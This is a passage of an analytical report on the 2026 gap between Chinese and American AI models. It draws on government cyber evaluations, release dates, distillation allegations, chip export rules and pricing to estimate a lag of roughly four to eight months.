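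K3 may be worse at hacking than at other things, and The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, might be the reason. A low cyber score is therefore weak evidence about its general ability. Still, Irregular, a private security company, reached a similar view of K3's strengths and weaknesses. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which closed models had begun to solve in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest suite. The company thought the remaining gap had less to do with basic security knowledge than with staying reliable over long operations.

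AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older. The upper figure comes from the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse on the network than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. Both open-weight models in the new comparison are Chinese, so the estimated lag also applies to Chinese models.

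AISI cautioned that its setup probably understates the ability of open-weight models slightly, because it did not look for ways to get the best out of them, so the true lag may be a little shorter. Another of its caveats suggests the lag could be longer. GLM-5.2 only matched models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. How soon open-weight models would make a similar jump was still unknown.

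Z.ai's next model suggests they might do so quite soon. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. If the two scores are comparable, Z.ai needed about four months to come close to the April model on this one test. The comparison needs some caution, though, because developers' scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 had looked better than CAISI's. CAISI also looked at GLM-5.3, and NIST lists an item on the model among the center's later news.

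By then the best American models had improved again. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which its designers had hardened and left without any deliberate way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, that GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

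AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only three models as having taken the test, all from OpenAI (the two in the title and GPT-5.6 Sol), so it does not measure whether Chinese models lag. But it shows how quickly an apparent tie can go out of date. In July, K3 drew level with Sol in Arena's text ranking, and by December the two newer OpenAI models could reliably do something that Sol could not do at all.

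The government tests put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones in 2026, with the largest gaps on long or unfamiliar tasks. The American lead was persistent but shorter than a year. If six months is the threshold for a decisive lead, whether the United States had one depends on the model and the test. The last broad evaluation was of GLM-5.2 in July, and most of the newer evidence is about hacking, so it is a poor guide to how K3 compares with American models on other tasks.

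## Release dates, unreleased models and computing power

Every estimate of the lag starts from release dates. The table lists the main releases from April, when DeepSeek released a preview of V4 (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) gives the release months for Z.ai's summer models and Qwen3.8-Max.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Country |
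|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organizations only) | United States |
| April | GPT-5.5 | United States |
| 24 April | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | China |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | China |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | United States |
| June | GLM-5.2 | China |
| By 16 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | United States |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | China |
| July | Qwen3.8-Max (preview) | China |
| August | GLM-5.3 | China |
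| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | United States |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | United States |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | United States |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | United States |
| 23 November | GLM-5.4 | China |

Measuring China's lag from these dates requires deciding which American model a Chinese one matched, and developers and outside testers disagree about that. *DeepSeek-V4 Preview*, an unofficial English copy of DeepSeek's April announcement, rates V4 Pro's coding as close to that of Claude Opus 4.6 when Opus answers without reasoning at length first, and behind it otherwise. It ranks V4 Pro slightly below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in general knowledge. Opus 4.6 was released in February, so by DeepSeek's account the lag in coding was a little over two months. CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 instead and calculated a lag of eight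 months.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives K3's results on eight coding benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, on all eight, and beat Claude Fable 5 on three. Its reasoning was weaker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5% without tools, compared with 53.3% for Fable 5 and 49.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch's broader index put K3 four to five months behind.

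DeepSeek's figures for V4.1 Flash look similar. It scored 74.2 on a software engineering benchmark where GPT-5.6 Sol, at least eight weeks older, scored 73.0, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. It scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. By their own figures, Chinese labs caught up in coding within two or three months but were much further behind on hard academic questions.

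### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which made it the largest open model in the world, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It contains 896 "expert" subnetworks but uses only 16 of them for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Moonshot estimated that this design and better training made K3 use computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2.

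Moonshot released the weights by 27 July, as promised. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, listed the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, so most users would have to rent access. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience".

K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol and $10 and $50 for Fable 5. But Thompson (2026) argued in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that price per token was probably the wrong measure, because K3 reportedly needed many more tokens than Sol to reach an answer. At these prices, K3 stops being cheaper than Sol once it uses between 1.7 and 2 times as many tokens, and stops being cheaper than Fable 5 once it uses 3.3 times as many.

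Investors reacted badly. On 17 July the South Korean and Taiwanese markets closed down more than 6% and Japan's closed down 4%, according to ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). An index of chip companies lost about 10% over the week, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article. One market analyst calculated that the estimated values of OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped by $314 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026).

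The fall had other causes besides K3. Oil prices were rising after American attacks in Iran, and shares in the memory-chip maker Micron had been falling since late June. The fall is also poor evidence about who led in AI, because investors were worried mainly about profits, and a cheap model can reduce the leader's profits even if it is slightly worse than the leader's model.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Both drew lessons about losing the race from K3, although its developer ranked it behind two American models.

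Thompson thought the leading American labs would be fine. A company that uses open weights avoids the cost of developing a model but still has to pay to run it, and labs that produce a correct answer with fewer tokens keep an advantage. In *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, Lango (2026) also thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. K3 soon ran into a shortage of AI chips, which Lango took as a sign that cheaper models may increase demand for hardware. By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI.

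### Models the American labs held back

Comparisons of public models can understate the American lead, because the American labs had stronger models that most people could not use. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it to only a handful of organizations, judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 but about three months after Mythos Preview.

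Even through Fable 5, the public could not use all of the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic passes questions on some sensitive topics to the older Opus 4.8, and Moonshot noted that Fable 5's scores in its comparison may include answers from Opus 4.8. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests and then offered it first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

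The autumn's mathematical results are more striking. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions, which Aaronson (2026) discussed in *The Mathocalypse*. On 26 October it released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The result involves spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. GeekRadar (2026) described it in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

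OpenAI's public models were also strong at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on FrontierMath's hardest tier as 98%. In July, K3 had done worse on FrontierMath than a model OpenAI released in 2025. Still, the proofs show only what one American lab can do. Measuring a national gap would require knowing how Chinese labs' best models, including unreleased ones, do on equally difficult problems.

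Chinese labs have unreleased models. DeepSeek was training one with 2 trillion parameters in September and planned another with 8 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site The Information. DeepSeek (2026) described V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in a new family. Outsiders cannot measure the hidden American lead because they cannot see either country's unreleased models.

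If American labs hold back their best models for about three months and Chinese labs release theirs immediately, the American lead is roughly seven to eleven months, three months more than the four to eight that outside testers found. That is more than six months but still less than a year. This estimate is probably too high, because Chinese labs also need time to prepare a release and some of the outside comparisons already included Mythos Preview.

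### Distillation

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying American models by distillation. The agencies alleged that the companies had bought bulk subscriptions since 2024 and trained their own models on the answers (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). They valued the copied capabilities in the billions and claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it gave as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance.

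The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Anthropic is not a neutral source on this subject. In July it had urged Washington to tighten export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, according to Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

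If the allegations are true, they help explain how Chinese labs stayed so close with fewer chips. Training a model on another model's finished answers takes much less computing power than having it find those answers by trial and error. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so a lab that relied on it alone could stay close indefinitely but not overtake. No leading Chinese lab seems to rely on distillation alone. K3's wins over Fable 5 in coding suggest that Moonshot added a good deal of its own work.

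Distillation also exposes a weakness in Marcus's argument that nobody has a technical moat. Rivals can copy an advance this way only while they have access to the leader's outputs, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic began to restrict that access much more aggressively. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes another report by The Information, in which Chinese researchers say that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

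The restrictions show signs of working. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters, though the company says it performs like a model with two to three trillion.

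In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that the lag was three to six months and could grow to nine if American companies shut off distillation completely. Later coverage, such as *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), also linked the nine months to export controls. But the researchers made their estimate before Washington announced its new chip rule on 16 November. If the rule and the safeguards against distillation both work, nine months may be too low.

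### Chips and data centers

Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing single sites can mislead, but national figures also show a wide US lead. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that the United States has 74% of the world's computing capacity. Parekh reports that Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power this year as Huawei's.

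Chinese labs made up part of the shortfall by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China, and this access was vital to training K3. K3 now looks more like evidence of a gap in American chip controls than evidence that they were failing, as it had seemed in July, because Moonshot could legally rent many of the chips it could not import.

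The Commerce Department moved to close that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Data centers in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a license to host advanced chips for Chinese users above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the rough estimate in 凤凰网's article, training a model with 2 trillion parameters takes about 30,000 such chips. Moonshot canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. People familiar with the company said it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

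This evidence matters most if a decisive lead is defined as lock-in, because a country that can no longer get enough chips, or learn from the leader's models, may lose the means of catching up. But existing data centers have 90 days, until about mid-February, to obtain a license, and a model released in December reflects computing that its developer used months earlier. The 2026 releases therefore can't show whether the rule will lock in an American lead.

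### Efficiency, prices and Huawei's chips

Chinese labs have dealt with shortages before. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said they had found ways to make attention about ten times more efficient. Attention is the process a model uses to determine which parts of a text are relevant to each other. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek says the model needs 437 times less memory to keep track of earlier text than the company's first model did in 2023. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so the leading labs can copy them, which makes these gains less useful for catching up.

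DeepSeek charged $0.60 per million tokens of output at off-peak times and twice that at peak times. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) puts the price of Claude Fable 5.1 at $50, 42 to 83 times as much. American companies have also cut prices on their smaller models. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $1.20 per million tokens of output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Marcus predicted this kind of price war, though DeepSeek also quadrupled its prices in August before cutting them in September.

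For many customers the cheaper models are good enough. Larridin, a company that measures businesses' use of AI, found that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The delivery company DoorDash uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for easier ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens within a year of their launch, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). These figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of the market. But if most customers don't need the best model, having it brings a smaller economic advantage.

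Gul also argues that China is hard to beat because it has dozens of capable developers and therefore no single point of failure. This protects the country against one company's mistakes, but less against the November measures, because labs that rent the same Nvidia chips and learn from the same American models can all be hurt at once.

Chinese chips could reduce that dependence. Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that in June they worked well for running models but struggled with the harder job of training them. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and that the model reached the top three on OpenRouter by the end of June. As of September, no Chinese developer had advertised training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips.

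DeepSeek has gone furthest in adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. It has published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026), and the system already handles large-scale traffic (EconoTimes, *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips*, 2026). In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027, and say that it cannot buy the computing power it needs.

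Anthropic, an American lab, has chosen to slow down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The release pause gives Chinese labs a chance to catch up with Anthropic's public models, but OpenAI and Google have made no such commitment. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Chinese labs also can't distill a model that Anthropic keeps to itself, so the pause could narrow the gap between public models without narrowing the gap between the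 labs' best models.
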